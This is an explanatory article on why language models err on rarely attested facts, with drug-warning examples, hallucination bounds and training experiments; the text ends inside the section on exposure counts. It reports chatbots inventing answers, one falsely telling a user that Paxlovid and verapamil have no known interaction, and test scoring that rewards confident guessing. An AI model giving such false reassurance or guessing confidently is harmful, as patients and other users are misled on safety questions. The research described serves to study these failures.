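# Rarely attested knowledge and the reliability of language models on safety-critical questions

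## What rarely attested knowledge is and why safety questions depend on it

Rarely attested knowledge means facts that appear only a few times in the text language models learn from. A language model is a computer program, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that produces text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Almost all the facts it can produce without looking them up come from the documents its developers trained it on, which repeat some facts thousands of times and others once or twice. Many researchers suspect that models most often give wrong answers in a confident tone when asked about the rarely repeated facts. If so, the problem is most serious in medicine, law and emergency work, where preventing harm often depends on an obscure fact.

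Ciprofloxacin is a common antibiotic, with more than three million prescriptions in the United States in 2023. Most writing about it concerns the infections it treats. But people with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, must not take it because it can make the weakness worse. Pfizer's prescribing text, *ciprofloxacin injection*, reports deaths and patients who needed a ventilator. A condition that a drug treats is an indication, and a condition in which doctors must not give the drug is a contraindication. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) uses ciprofloxacin as its running example to study how unevenly ordinary writing covers the two.

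The attestation count of a fact is the number of times a body of text states that fact. A fact can have a low count even if the text mentions its subject often. Ciprofloxacin is a well-known drug, for example, but the fact that it is dangerous for people with myasthenia gravis can be stated much less often than the fact that it treats urinary infections. The many facts with low counts make up the long tail.

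For this example to hold, "contraindication" has to cover strong warnings as well as formal prohibitions. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, the American drug regulator's label for the intravenous form, has a boxed warning at the top to avoid the drug in patients with myasthenia gravis. Its "Contraindications" section lists only allergy to this family of antibiotics and simultaneous use of tizanidine, a muscle relaxant.

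How often a fact is attested also depends on how specifically it is stated. The database that Rayeed and colleagues used lists the condition as *adult-onset* myasthenia gravis, while the articles and labels they searched name only myasthenia gravis. The general warning is uncommon but easy enough to find, but hardly any sources attest to it for the adult-onset form specifically. In a starker case from the same study, the label for the antifungal drug ketoconazole lists a dangerous heart rhythm, torsades de pointes, that neither the drug's Wikipedia article nor the research abstracts the researchers collected mention.

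### Rare in what sense

People who call a fact rare may mean any of four things, and the right response depends on which one they mean.

Myasthenia gravis is rare, affecting roughly 50 to 200 people in a million, but a condition's rarity alone is a poor guide to how much has been written about it. Inhalational anthrax is far rarer, yet it is one of ciprofloxacin's approved uses, and the 2001 attacks in the United States led to a great deal of writing about it. Conversely, a filing rule in one county's court may govern thousands of cases a year but appear in only one document. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) includes local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts in the long tail.

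A fact is "rarely attested" if people rarely write about it, however often it occurs in life. This is the kind of rarity that matters for training.

Rare knowledge may also be knowledge that people rarely ask about, which is different from knowledge that rarely appears in published text. Pharmacists answer questions about drug combinations all day, but few of their answers are published online. Questions that people ask often but that are rarely covered in text are a particular worry. Questions that are rare in both senses raise a measurement problem, because a test built from typical user questions will contain so few of them that its average score won't show how the model handles them.

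Finally, a fact may not be recorded anywhere. If nobody has studied two drugs together, a model can't learn from training or search whether they are safe to combine, so the only correct reply is that nobody knows.

Much safety information is scarce in ordinary prose but appears in official records such as drug labels, statute books and structured databases. For example, DrugCentral, an online drug database, includes the myasthenia gravis warning in its entry for ciprofloxacin. One authoritative statement is enough for a person who knows where to look, but it may teach almost nothing to a model that learns through repetition. Labels and statutes are public, so they may also be in the training text, but developers seldom disclose what they trained on. Scarcity in Wikipedia therefore suggests scarcity in the training text but doesn't establish it.

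### How a model comes to hold a fact

Training starts with an enormous amount of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. It repeats this over the whole collection of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this process uses only examples of text, with no labels marking statements as true or false.

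Each repetition of a fact in the training data pushes the model's parameters in the same direction. According to Badhe and colleagues, the expected size of the push is proportional to the fact's frequency, so a fact that appears once has a small effect that later adjustments can overwrite. Spelling and grammar avoid this problem because millions of sentences follow the same patterns. OpenAI compares this to sorting pet photographs. A program can learn to sort them into cats and dogs, but not by the animal's birthday, because nothing in the picture indicates it. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, built a theorem on this contrast that relates error to the share of training examples that are singletons, or facts seen exactly once.

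Suppose a language model is completing the sentence "Ciprofloxacin can be dangerous for people with". If it has only weakly learned the right ending, it still has to assign probability to possible endings, and gout, asthma and glaucoma all fit the sentence. Any of these wrong endings would read as smoothly as the right one.

Some rarely attested facts are less arbitrary than a birthday and can be inferred from more general ones. The myasthenia gravis warning, for example, applies to fluoroquinolones, the whole family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin. A model that has learned this rule, and that ciprofloxacin is a fluoroquinolone, could infer that the warning applies to ciprofloxacin without having seen a sentence that says so. Attestation counts don't measure whether a fact can be inferred this way, which is one reason to expect them to predict accuracy imperfectly.

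Training a model only to predict text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then apply post-training, which is further training on examples of good answers and on scores from human or automatic graders. This turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and sometimes abstains, either by declining to answer or by saying that it does not know. Post-training probably changes how a model uses the obscure facts it has learned more than it adds new ones. It can make a model more or less confident. Badhe and colleagues describe models that learn to hedge on obscure questions to avoid penalties for error. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that the usual tests push developers towards models that guess.

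All of this concerns closed-book answers, which a model produces from its parameters alone. For an open-book answer, a retrieval system first searches documents or a database and adds what it finds to the prompt. Many assistants now search the web when a question seems to call for it. The distinction still matters because an assistant may not search, or may find a page that omits the crucial information. A user who reads only the reply may have trouble telling which happened.

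### When a wrong answer costs more than none

Here, a question is safety-critical when a wrong answer does far more harm than no answer. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented capacity limit for an elevator. Both are errors, but only the wrong capacity limit can injure people.

A little arithmetic makes the definition usable. Let a correct answer be worth 1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L, and let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which beats abstaining only when

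p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the correctness threshold. If an error does as much harm as a correct answer does good, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the threshold is 90%, and if it is ninety-nine times, 99%. On a quiz with no penalty for errors, L is zero and a guess is always worth making. Safety-critical questions have a large L, so a model that answers them as if errors had no penalty will answer many that it should leave unanswered.

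Scoring abstention as zero is somewhat questionable, because it assumes that the person can easily consult a pharmacist or a printed label. Someone alone with a poisoned child may have no such option, and then abstaining does harm too. If abstaining scores −A instead of zero, the threshold for answering falls to (L − A) / (1 + L). With L at 9 and A at 4, it drops from 90% to 50%. Seldom-used emergency protocols are a difficult case because a wrong answer and no answer can both do serious harm.

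A confident error is a false answer that the model gives with no sign of doubt, and it is often made up. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. The intended answer was "Production Guild of Great Britain", but one chatbot answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and the other two made up something equally specific. Invented answers like these at least give a suspicious reader something to look up.

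False reassurance is harder to catch because it gives the patient no odd-looking claim to check. *Failing to check AI-generated advice could endanger patients*, a December 2023 release from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP), describes a question to ChatGPT about Paxlovid, a COVID-19 antiviral, and verapamil, a blood-pressure drug. The chatbot replied that no interactions had been reported, but the combination can lower blood pressure too far. It makes more sense to class this reply as an error of omission than as an invention, even though it is false, because the damage comes from the missing warning.

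Rarity may contribute to this sort of error because, in a body of text, a drug interaction that few people have written about looks much like one that does not exist. Most pairs of drugs call for no special warning, so "no known interaction" also sounds plausible. A model that abstained would instead write that it found no information on the pair and suggest asking a pharmacist.

Models also omit information for other reasons, so a missing warning does not prove that a model lacks the relevant fact. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of clinical answers, scores harm from missing content separately from harm from false or dangerous content, and focuses largely on models that withhold information they could have provided. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), which covers mental-health answers, calls omission "often a *silent* failure mode".

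### Rival explanations

Rarity is only one candidate explanation for confident errors, and some of the others produce answers that look exactly the same from outside.

False training text is the most obvious source of a model's errors. If enough web pages claim that an antibiotic is harmless for everyone, a model may repeat the claim. We would then expect to find the error itself in the training text, but not when a model fills a gap with something plausible. Kalai and colleagues argue that models would make errors even if their training text contained none, so false text cannot explain all errors, though it may explain a good part of them.

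Weak reasoning can also cause wrong answers. A model may have learned that ritonavir, one of Paxlovid's ingredients, slows the breakdown of many drugs, and that verapamil is one of them, yet fail to connect the two facts. Each fact could be well attested. A useful check is to put the needed facts in the prompt and see whether the answer improves.

Some errors were once correct, or at least standard advice. *Overview of Side-Effects of Antibacterial Fluoroquinolones*, a medical review, traces the myasthenia gravis warning from a caution in 2004, based on a case observation and the literature of the time, to the FDA's boxed warning of February 2011. Older descriptions of these drugs lack the boxed warning. An outdated fact can have a very high attestation count, but its replacement starts out rare, so learning the update can be a long-tail problem. The evidence may also change again, since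 the same review cites a later study of patients' records that could not confirm the link. A model's answer is sensibly judged against current official advice, and under the FDA label of March 2022, doctors should still avoid the drug in patients with myasthenia gravis.

Rarity could explain why a model lacks an answer, while incentives to guess could explain why it answers anyway. Most tests of language models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an abstention, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that admits doubt. Kalai and colleagues hold that developers, by selecting models on such scores, end up with confident guessers. A model's error and its confidence may therefore need separate explanations, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

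A model may also have stored a fact but fail to recall it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compares a fact that was never stored to an empty shelf, and a stored fact the model can't recall to a lost key. Frequency could matter in both cases, since a model that has seen a fact in only one wording may store it but recall it for only one wording of the question. More time to reason might help the model recall a stored fact, but it would not supply a missing one.

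No single method can settle these questions. Mathematical theory derives how much error must follow from rarity under stated assumptions, which real training may not satisfy. Controlled training experiments can establish cause because researchers set the number of repetitions themselves, but they usually use small models and artificial facts. Corpus counts use real text and real models but find only correlations. Tests of leading models measure current behaviour, mostly without access to the training text. Audits in medicine and law examine questions where errors can harm people, but in these questions rarity is hard to separate from difficulty, age and ambiguity. Trials of retrieval and abstention test which remedies work, but they also provide evidence about causes. If supplying one sentence corrects an error, the model could evidently read and use the fact, but it may never have learned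 the fact or may have been unable to recall it.

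## Mathematical theory: the share of facts seen once as a floor on error

Any collection of text is a sample that contains only some of the facts people write about, and the share it lacks can be estimated from the collection itself. Under certain assumptions, this missing share sets a floor on how often a base model states falsehoods.

### Estimating what a sample has missed

Imagine a large pile of notes, each stating one fact about a drug, with some facts on many notes and others on few. Someone draws ten notes at random, returning each to the pile before drawing the next, and finds these facts:

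A, B, A, C, D, A, B, E, F, A

Suppose ten notes contain one fact each. Fact A appears four times, B twice, and C, D, E and F once each. How likely is an eleventh note to contain a fact other than these six?

Alan Turing's estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of singletons divided by the number of draws. Here it gives 4/10, or 40%. Suppose any one of the ten notes was drawn after the other nine. Its fact is new only if the note is a singleton, as four of the ten are. Averaged over all possible samples, the singleton rate therefore equals the chance that a tenth note is new after nine. The chance that an eleventh is new after ten is slightly lower, by at most one divided by the number of draws, or 1/10 here.

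This chance is the missing mass. It measures how often new facts will turn up, not how many there are, so a missing mass of 40% could consist of two fairly common facts or thousands of rare ones. Four of the six distinct facts are singletons, but the singleton rate is 4/10 because its denominator is the number of notes.

Ten notes are far too few for a reliable estimate. Kalai and colleagues use a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz in their proof that, with 99% probability, the estimate is within about 0.006 of the true missing mass after a million draws. After ten draws, the guaranteed margin is too wide to be useful.

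### From missing facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala applied this estimate to base models in an idealised setting. Every training document states at most one fact, every stated fact is true, and the documents are drawn independently from one unchanging source. The model produces statements without a prompt. A typical statement is that Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. Nobody could work out from other sentences whether this is true.

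The theory rests on two main assumptions about such statements. The first is that false ones vastly outnumber true ones, as with statements about what someone ate for lunch. The second is that, given the training text, no statement missing from it is more likely to be true than any other.

They also need the model to be calibrated, in the sense that if we group together all the statements it produces with the same probability, each group has the same total probability under the model as in real text. Training pushes a base model towards this because it has to predict real text. If 40% of real statements are new and a model gives new statements only 10% of its probability, it predicts badly whenever one appears, and further training will correct this.

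The rest of the argument is short. Real text keeps producing facts that the training documents lack, at a rate equal to the missing mass. A calibrated model reserves roughly that much probability for statements it has not seen. It has no way to pick out the true ones, and nearly all of them are false, so nearly all of the reserved probability goes to falsehoods. With 99% probability, for n training documents,

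rate of false statements ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n.

Kalai and Vempala describe a program that almost meets this floor, which shows that the floor cannot be raised much. The program memorises every fact in its training text. With probability equal to the singleton rate, it picks an unseen statement at random, and otherwise it repeats a memorised fact. It is almost perfectly calibrated, and its rate of false statements never exceeds the singleton rate.

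That program repeats a fact it saw once as accurately as a fact it saw a thousand times. Its false statements are all absent from its training text. The theorem uses singletons to estimate how much is missing from that text, and does not imply that a model must get the singletons themselves wrong. This distinction matters here because an obscure contraindication may well appear two or three times in the training text. Training experiments are needed to find out whether a real network retains such a fact.

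### Reducing the problem to "is this answer valid?"

Kalai and Vempala's model doesn't include questions or the option of saying "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang added both, in the September 2025 preprint from OpenAI and then in *Nature* in April 2026. Their proof uses an easier task, sorting answers into valid and invalid, as an intermediate step.

Take questions about birthdays, each with one right date and 364 wrong ones. Build a test in which half the items are valid answers from the training source and half are wrong answers picked at random. Any language model can serve as a sorter, because it assigns a probability to every answer. Count an answer as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/364, and as "invalid" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

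error in generating ≥ 2 × error in sorting − (valid answers / wrong answers) − miscalibration.

The factor of 2 arises because a mistake counts for more when the model generates answers than when it classifies them. Suppose the model classifies a wrong date as valid. That date makes up 1/728 of the test, since wrong answers are half the items and are spread evenly over 364 dates. But the model gave the date a probability above 1/364, so it generates the date more than twice as often as the date appears on the test.

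Now suppose the model classifies a right answer as invalid. A calibrated model gives low-probability answers the same total probability as they have in real text. The valid answers in that group can account for very little of this total, because each has a probability of at most 1/364, so the rest must go to wrong answers.

The last step is to bound the sorting error for facts without a pattern. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one right answer, picked at random from a list and independently of the answers to all other questions. The training text sometimes gives the answer and sometimes says "I don't know". If the text never answers a question, training cannot depend on the right answer, so they can treat that answer as if it were drawn after training ended. On average, no sorter can do better than a coin toss on an answer drawn that late. The sorting error is therefore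 at least half the missing mass, apart from chance variation. Doubling this bound gives the whole missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

### The bound, term by term

Put together, these steps give the arbitrary-facts bound. For any training method, with at least 99% probability,

error ≥ singleton rate − 2/(fewest wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration.

- **Error** is the probability of a wrong answer when the questions come from the same source as the training questions.
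- **Singleton rate** is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Examples that say "I don't know" do not count as answers.
- **2/(fewest wrong answers per question)** allows for the two valid replies to every question, the right answer and "I don't know".
- **(35 + 6 ln N)/√N** allows for chance variation in the sample. N is the number of training examples and ln is the natural logarithm.
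- **Miscalibration** is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to answers above the sorting threshold and the total that real text gives them.

Mathematically, the last term should be small in a base model. If the model gave the high-probability answers too much total weight, scaling them all down slightly would improve its predictions. Once training reaches a point where no such adjustment helps, the gap is zero.

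The authors also give an upper bound, again by describing a program. It memorises every question that the training text answers. On any other question it abstains as often as the training text does, and the rest of the time it guesses at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and with at least 99% probability its

error ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate/(most wrong answers per question + 1) + 13/√N.

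Suppose that the singleton rate is 0.20 and every question has 364 wrong answers. The second term of the lower bound is then 2/364, or about 0.005. Before subtracting miscalibration, the figures are:

| Training examples (N) | Allowance for chance | Floor on error | Upper bound for the memorising program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

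With a hundred million examples, the two bounds are nearly equal. With a million, the allowance for chance is more than half of the singleton rate, and below roughly 330,000 examples the floor is negative. This matters when applying the theorem to a narrow subject. In a collection of 50,000 statements about contraindications, for example, the singleton rate would have to exceed about 0.45 for the floor to be above zero.

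Much of that loss arises because the published formula, for simplicity, merges two separate allowances for chance into one larger one. Keeping them separate, as in the intermediate lines of the proof, gives an allowance of about 0.04 at a million examples and a floor of about 0.155. For small collections, the true minimum is probably closer to the singleton rate than the value given by the published formula.

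The paper's example is looser than its theorem. In the example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. This counts each distinct fact once, while the theorem counts every statement, including repeats. For the ten notes above, the theorem's method gives 40% and the example's gives 67%.

### Questions with only two possible answers

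The question "Do these two drugs interact?" has only one wrong answer, so the second term of the lower bound is 2/1. Subtracting 2 from a singleton rate of 0.20 gives −1.8, and since an error rate can't be negative, the bound gives no information. Even with unlimited data and perfect calibration, a singleton rate of 0.20 gives a positive floor only when every question has more than ten wrong answers.

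The upper bound still holds, at 0.20 − 0.20/2, or 0.10, plus the small allowance for chance, because the memorising program guesses on yes/no questions that its training text never answered and gets half of them right.

For this case Kalai and colleagues offer a different theorem. It covers multiple-choice questions with C options, exactly one valid answer and no possibility of abstaining:

error ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest possible sorting error.

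The last factor is the smallest sorting error that any model of a given design could reach, with any threshold. With two options, the multiplier is 1 and the bound has no miscalibration term. One example is a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two words before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". The two words before the gap are "out of" in both sentences, so the model can't tell them apart and must be wrong at least half the time.

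However, this theorem is about the limits of a model's design and does not account for rarity. A large network could store almost any table of yes/no answers, so its lowest possible sorting error may be near zero even for facts that its training text never mentioned. Kalai and colleagues prove a stronger version in their supplement, which uses the sorting error of the particular trained model. If whether two drugs interact were as random as a coin toss, the average error under that version would be at least half the missing mass, which matches the 0.10 above.

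Most pairs of drugs do not interact, so "no" is usually the right answer to a question about whether two drugs interact. Suppose 20% of the questions concern pairs that the training text never covers, and 5% of those pairs interact. A model that answers "no" to all of them is wrong on only 1% of all questions, but it misses every uncovered interaction. A calibrated base model would answer "yes" to a random 5% of them. It would be wrong on about 1.9% of all questions and still miss 95% of the uncovered interactions. A model can therefore have a low average error and still miss nearly all the interactions that its training text does not cover. The theory also counts a missed warning and a false alarm as equally bad.

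### What carries over to safety questions

The bound describes average error on questions that come from the same source as the training text. Patients and lawyers ask a different mix of questions. Suppose 90% of the statements in a collection concern common drugs, with a missing mass of 2%, and 10% concern obscure drugs, with a missing mass of 60%. The overall missing mass is about 8%. A hospital pharmacist who divides her questions equally between the two groups faces a missing mass of 31%, while a patient who asks only about common drugs faces 2%. Kalai and colleagues expect error to be higher when users' questions differ from the training text, but it could also be lower. Kalai and Vempala provide a version of the bound for several types of facts, with a separate singleton rate for each, so a floor for contraindications need not depend on the figures for birthdays.

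The assumption that facts have no pattern fits some safety questions much better than others. A county court's filing deadline could as easily be 21 days as 28, and a reader could not work out which from the deadlines of neighbouring courts. A telephone number in an emergency protocol is just as hard to infer. But a pharmacologist can often predict drug interactions from how the body breaks down each drug. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to make errors on facts that follow from rules, such as whether 572 is less than 120,523.

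The theorem still holds when facts follow a mild pattern. Some unseen statements may be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, but a correction term in the bound is then multiplied by r. If people eat the same lunch every day, r becomes so large that the bound is useless. A warning that applies to a whole family of antibiotics follows a similarly strong pattern. The theory gives no floor on errors about such facts, and a model that gets them wrong has failed to make an inference it could have made.

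The theory also does not explain all the errors above the floor. Language models are notorious for inventing books and articles, even in fields where the real ones are widely cited. Publications are seldom singletons, since the same title appears on authors' web pages, in indexes and in other people's reference lists. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. Kalai and colleagues attribute the errors to a poor fit between neural networks and this kind of information, which a simple database would hold more reliably. Under either explanation, a model can get a fact wrong even if its training data mentions it several times. A drug warning that appears in twenty documents may be just as vulnerable to error, yet it would not count toward the singleton rate.

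The result also applies to calibrated base models, whereas the public mostly uses assistants that have been through post-training. With a singleton rate of 0.20 and a hundred million examples, the bound amounts to

error + miscalibration ≥ 0.18.

A model can therefore reduce its errors to 3% if its miscalibration is at least 15%. Post-training seems to disturb calibration. OpenAI's preprint reproduces plots showing that GPT-4, a 2023 model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. However, the plots cover only the model's confidence in options A to D. Kalai and Vempala define calibration over whole statements, which they concede would be impractical to compute for many models.

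The simplest way to avoid this floor is to abstain. The same preprint describes a system that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system never errs, but it is badly calibrated because "I don't know" is much rarer in ordinary text. Adding such replies to the training text does not remove the floor, since a calibrated base model produces them only as often as they appear in that text. Further abstention has to come from post-training or the design of the system, and from scoring rules that make abstention worthwhile.

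Post-training can't supply the missing answers, though. When the training text never answers a question and no pattern reveals the answer, a closed-book model can be right only by luck. For such facts, the missing mass limits how many questions the model can answer correctly, and post-training determines how many of the remaining questions it answers confidently but wrongly and how many it declines to answer. This limit on knowledge holds more firmly for deployed assistants than the floor on error does, but nobody outside the companies can calculate it without the training text.

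### Giving up calibration without abstaining

If calibration forces a model to make errors, perhaps an uncalibrated model could answer new questions safely. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that within Kalai and Vempala's framework it could not. They define the innovation rate as the probability that a model produces a statement absent from its training text. Let K be the largest possible number of true statements and U the number of possible statements that the training text lacks. For any tolerated chance of failure d greater than K/U, they prove that with probability at least 1 − d,

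rate of false statements ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(d × U)).

If a million of a billion possible statements are true and d is 5%, the bracket is about 0.98, so at least about 98% of what the model produces beyond its training text is false. The formula does not include calibration. The proof assumes only that true statements are scarce and that the training text gives no hint about which unseen ones are true.

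Das and Srivastava's bound does not include the size of the training text either. Under the same two assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound weakens as the training text grows, and in this example it becomes uninformative after about a thousand documents. They avoided this by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in real text, which Das and Srivastava do not assume.

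They also prove a bound that holds with higher probability, 1 − K/U, or 99.9% in the example. If a model that goes beyond its text spreads its probability over many new statements, most of it lands on falsehoods because there are so many of them. If it concentrates the probability on a few, each is almost certainly false. But the guaranteed error is only the innovation rate divided by K + 1, about a millionth of that rate here. Their bounds in terms of missing mass are weaker than Kalai and Vempala's main result by at least another such factor. With realistic numbers of facts, these versions show little more than that the error rate is above zero.

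Das and Srivastava tested the idea on very small models that predict each word from the few words before it. They trained the models on 2,350 short customer reviews and measured the innovation rate, which is the share of generated texts that were not in the training set. A human judge and four language models then decided whether each text could pass as a review. The innovation rate closely tracked the share of texts that failed. The experiment is weak evidence about drug warnings, because passing as a review depends more on making sense than on being factually correct.

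The harder problem is that the framework treats every statement outside the source as false. A model that infers the ciprofloxacin warning from the general one for fluoroquinolones is innovating, yet its conclusion is true and could protect a patient. The assumption that unseen statements are all equally likely to be true rules out this kind of reasoning, so the 98% figure applies far better to birthdays and filing deadlines than to pharmacology. Das and Srivastava note that retrieval fits their framework if the retrieved documents count as part of the observed text. A system with retrieval can still go beyond that text, and then the same bounds apply.

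### Adding more data

A larger collection of text should leave out fewer facts. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove that with enough accurate training data the probability of error can be made arbitrarily small. They are responding to a theorem by Xu and colleagues (2024), not to the singleton floor. Xu and colleagues used the theory of computation to prove that, for some possible set of right answers, every language model errs on infinitely many inputs.

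Suzuki and colleagues reply that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. Suppose someone picks the number 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Infinitely many numbers are greater than 20, but the chance of picking one greater than 20 is about one in a million. Similarly, a model could fail on an infinite set of inputs and hardly ever receive one of them.

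They misread Kalai and Vempala's theorem when they set it aside as being about training data whose distribution differs from the real world's. Kalai and Vempala draw their training text from the same distribution on which they measure error, and their floor arises because a finite sample misses part of that distribution.

The two results are compatible. Suzuki and colleagues prove theirs with a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. As the data grow, they come to include almost every question that anyone is likely to ask, so the program's error approaches zero. In Turing's terms, the missing mass approaches zero, and the singleton floor falls with it.

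The program has to see nearly all the inputs up to some length, and their number grows exponentially with that length. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10^28 strings of twenty characters. Suzuki and colleagues say this is not an estimate of how much data real models need, because real language has structure that a good learner can exploit. They also prove that without assumptions about that structure, any method needs an exponential amount of data in the worst case. Arbitrary facts have little structure to exploit, so more text helps only if it contains the missing facts.

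Collecting more training text may not quickly add the rare facts that are missing. Kalai and Vempala note that developers remove duplicates from training text, and that in many kinds of data a steady fraction of the distinct items appear only once, however large the collection becomes. This suggests that the number of rare items keeps growing, although the singleton rate is a different measure and can still fall as common items accumulate. Suzuki and colleagues also assume that the right answers stay fixed, but drug labels and court rules change.

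## Training experiments that vary how often a fact appears

The theorems estimate how much a body of text leaves out, but they don't establish how many times a fact must appear in the training text before a network can repeat it. To measure this, researchers usually train models on invented facts. A program creates thousands of fictional people, gives each a random birth date, birthplace, university and employer, and uses sentence templates to turn these details into short biographies. The experimenter chooses how many biographies of each person go into the training text. After training, the experimenter measures recall by asking the model to complete sentences about these people, and fabrication by letting it write freely and counting the false statements.

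This design can establish cause because the common and rare facts differ only in frequency. In ordinary text, a warning that appears thousands of times is usually also older, phrased in more ways and surrounded by more related facts, and any of these could be the reason a model gets it right. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) assigned invented people to nine groups in rotation and showed each group to the model a different number of times, from 1 to 256. If recall differs between the groups, the number of exposures must be responsible. An exposure is one encounter with a fact during training, so a fact with an attestation count of 5 gets 50 exposures if the model goes through the text ten times.

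### False output and the singleton rate

*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in February 2026) reports the first experiments on Kalai and Vempala's floor on hallucination. Miao and Kearns began with bigram models, which are far simpler than neural networks and choose each item based only on the one before it. Each fact was a row of six items from the film database IMDb: actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. After "drama", such a model picks a year from all the dramas in its training rows, so it can easily give a film the wrong year.

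To control the singleton rate, Miao and Kearns copied each true row a random number of times, using a skewed distribution that gives a few rows many copies. They trained each model on 10,000 rows drawn from the resulting data and had it generate 10,000 more. As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of generated rows that were false rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%.

The theorem's lower bound on the hallucination rate is the singleton rate minus miscalibration, so a hallucination rate of 50% at a singleton rate of 100% is possible only if miscalibration is large. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate. They don't claim that the slope of one half holds generally, because it varied with model type, model capacity and the data.

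Because the training set was fixed at 10,000 rows, a lower singleton rate also meant fewer different facts, so these models had fewer facts to learn and more examples of each on average. The experiment shows that changing how often facts appear changes the amount of false output, but not that the singletons themselves are the facts the models get wrong.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four older neural networks, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again learned faster, made fewer false statements and had better recall when the text contained fewer singletons.

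### Why overconfidence can reduce invention

If error and miscalibration together cannot fall below some minimum, deliberately raising miscalibration might lower error. Miao and Kearns tested this in T5-Small at a singleton rate of about 28%. They repeated a random 5% of the training examples ten times each during the last third of training, and the rate of false output fell by roughly 40%.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 60 of every 100 statements a model writes are recalled and 40 are invented. If repetition doubles the weight of the recalled statements, the ratio becomes 120 to 40, and the invented share falls from 40% to 25%. The model has learned no new facts, but it guesses less often because it has become overconfident about some of the facts it already had.

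This works when the model can choose its subject, but a direct question fixes the subject. Miao and Kearns therefore measured prompted recall separately, by checking the most likely completion of sentences such as "[Name]'s birthday is". After the late repetition in T5-Small, the error rate on these prompts stayed about the same, whereas without the repetition it would have kept falling slowly. Someone who asks whether a particular drug is safe with a particular disease is giving a prompt, so the 40% reduction is weak evidence about the answer they will get. A model writing a general summary of the drug might well make fewer false statements after such training, but it could do so partly by leaving out the rare warnings.

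The result also depends on the type of network. Both GPT-2 models produced *more* false output after late repetition, and repetition at the start of training reduced it by only 8–10%. In the T5 models, early repetition made no difference to the final rate of false output. Repeating examples at both stages did not help any of the four models. The GPT-2 figures are more relevant to today's large chatbots, which generally share GPT-2's design of reading text from left to right. Miao and Kearns suspect that repeating singletons would work better than repeating random examples, but they have not tested this. They also warn that a model may start outputting the repeated facts when nobody asked for them.

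### How many exposures a fact needs

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured in bits how much knowledge networks store. Each invented birthday in their data, for example, is one of 67,200 possible dates and takes about 16 bits to record. Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English textbooks. A lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to be why a large model misses a drug warning.

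These figures come from text that contained only biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in seven parts of worthless text for each useful part, models given 100 exposures stored a twentieth as much. Even with 1,000 exposures, models trained on the mixture stored slightly less than models given 100 exposures without the worthless text. When the researchers put the same marker in front of every useful passage, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, the loss shrank from twentyfold to twofold. The models learned to prioritize the marked passages without being told that the marker indicated useful text.

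Real web text has a similar effect. Lu and Zhang put the biographies of 20,000 people into a billion tokens of educational web pages and trained a network of about 42 million parameters. It rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement in recall came between about 10 and 100 exposures. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 70 million parameters on text that was one-fifth biographies, covering 320,000 invented people. Recall was close to zero even though each person appeared about 3,000 times over 512 billion tokens.

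Dividing the counts by the amount of text resolves the apparent contradiction between the two results. Eight appearances in a billion tokens is one in every 125 million, and 3,000 appearances in 512 billion is one in every 170 million. The rates are similar, and both networks failed. The experiments differ in other ways, so the match may be partly luck, but it suggests that learning a fact depends on how frequently it appears in the text, and that an attestation count means little without the size of the text.

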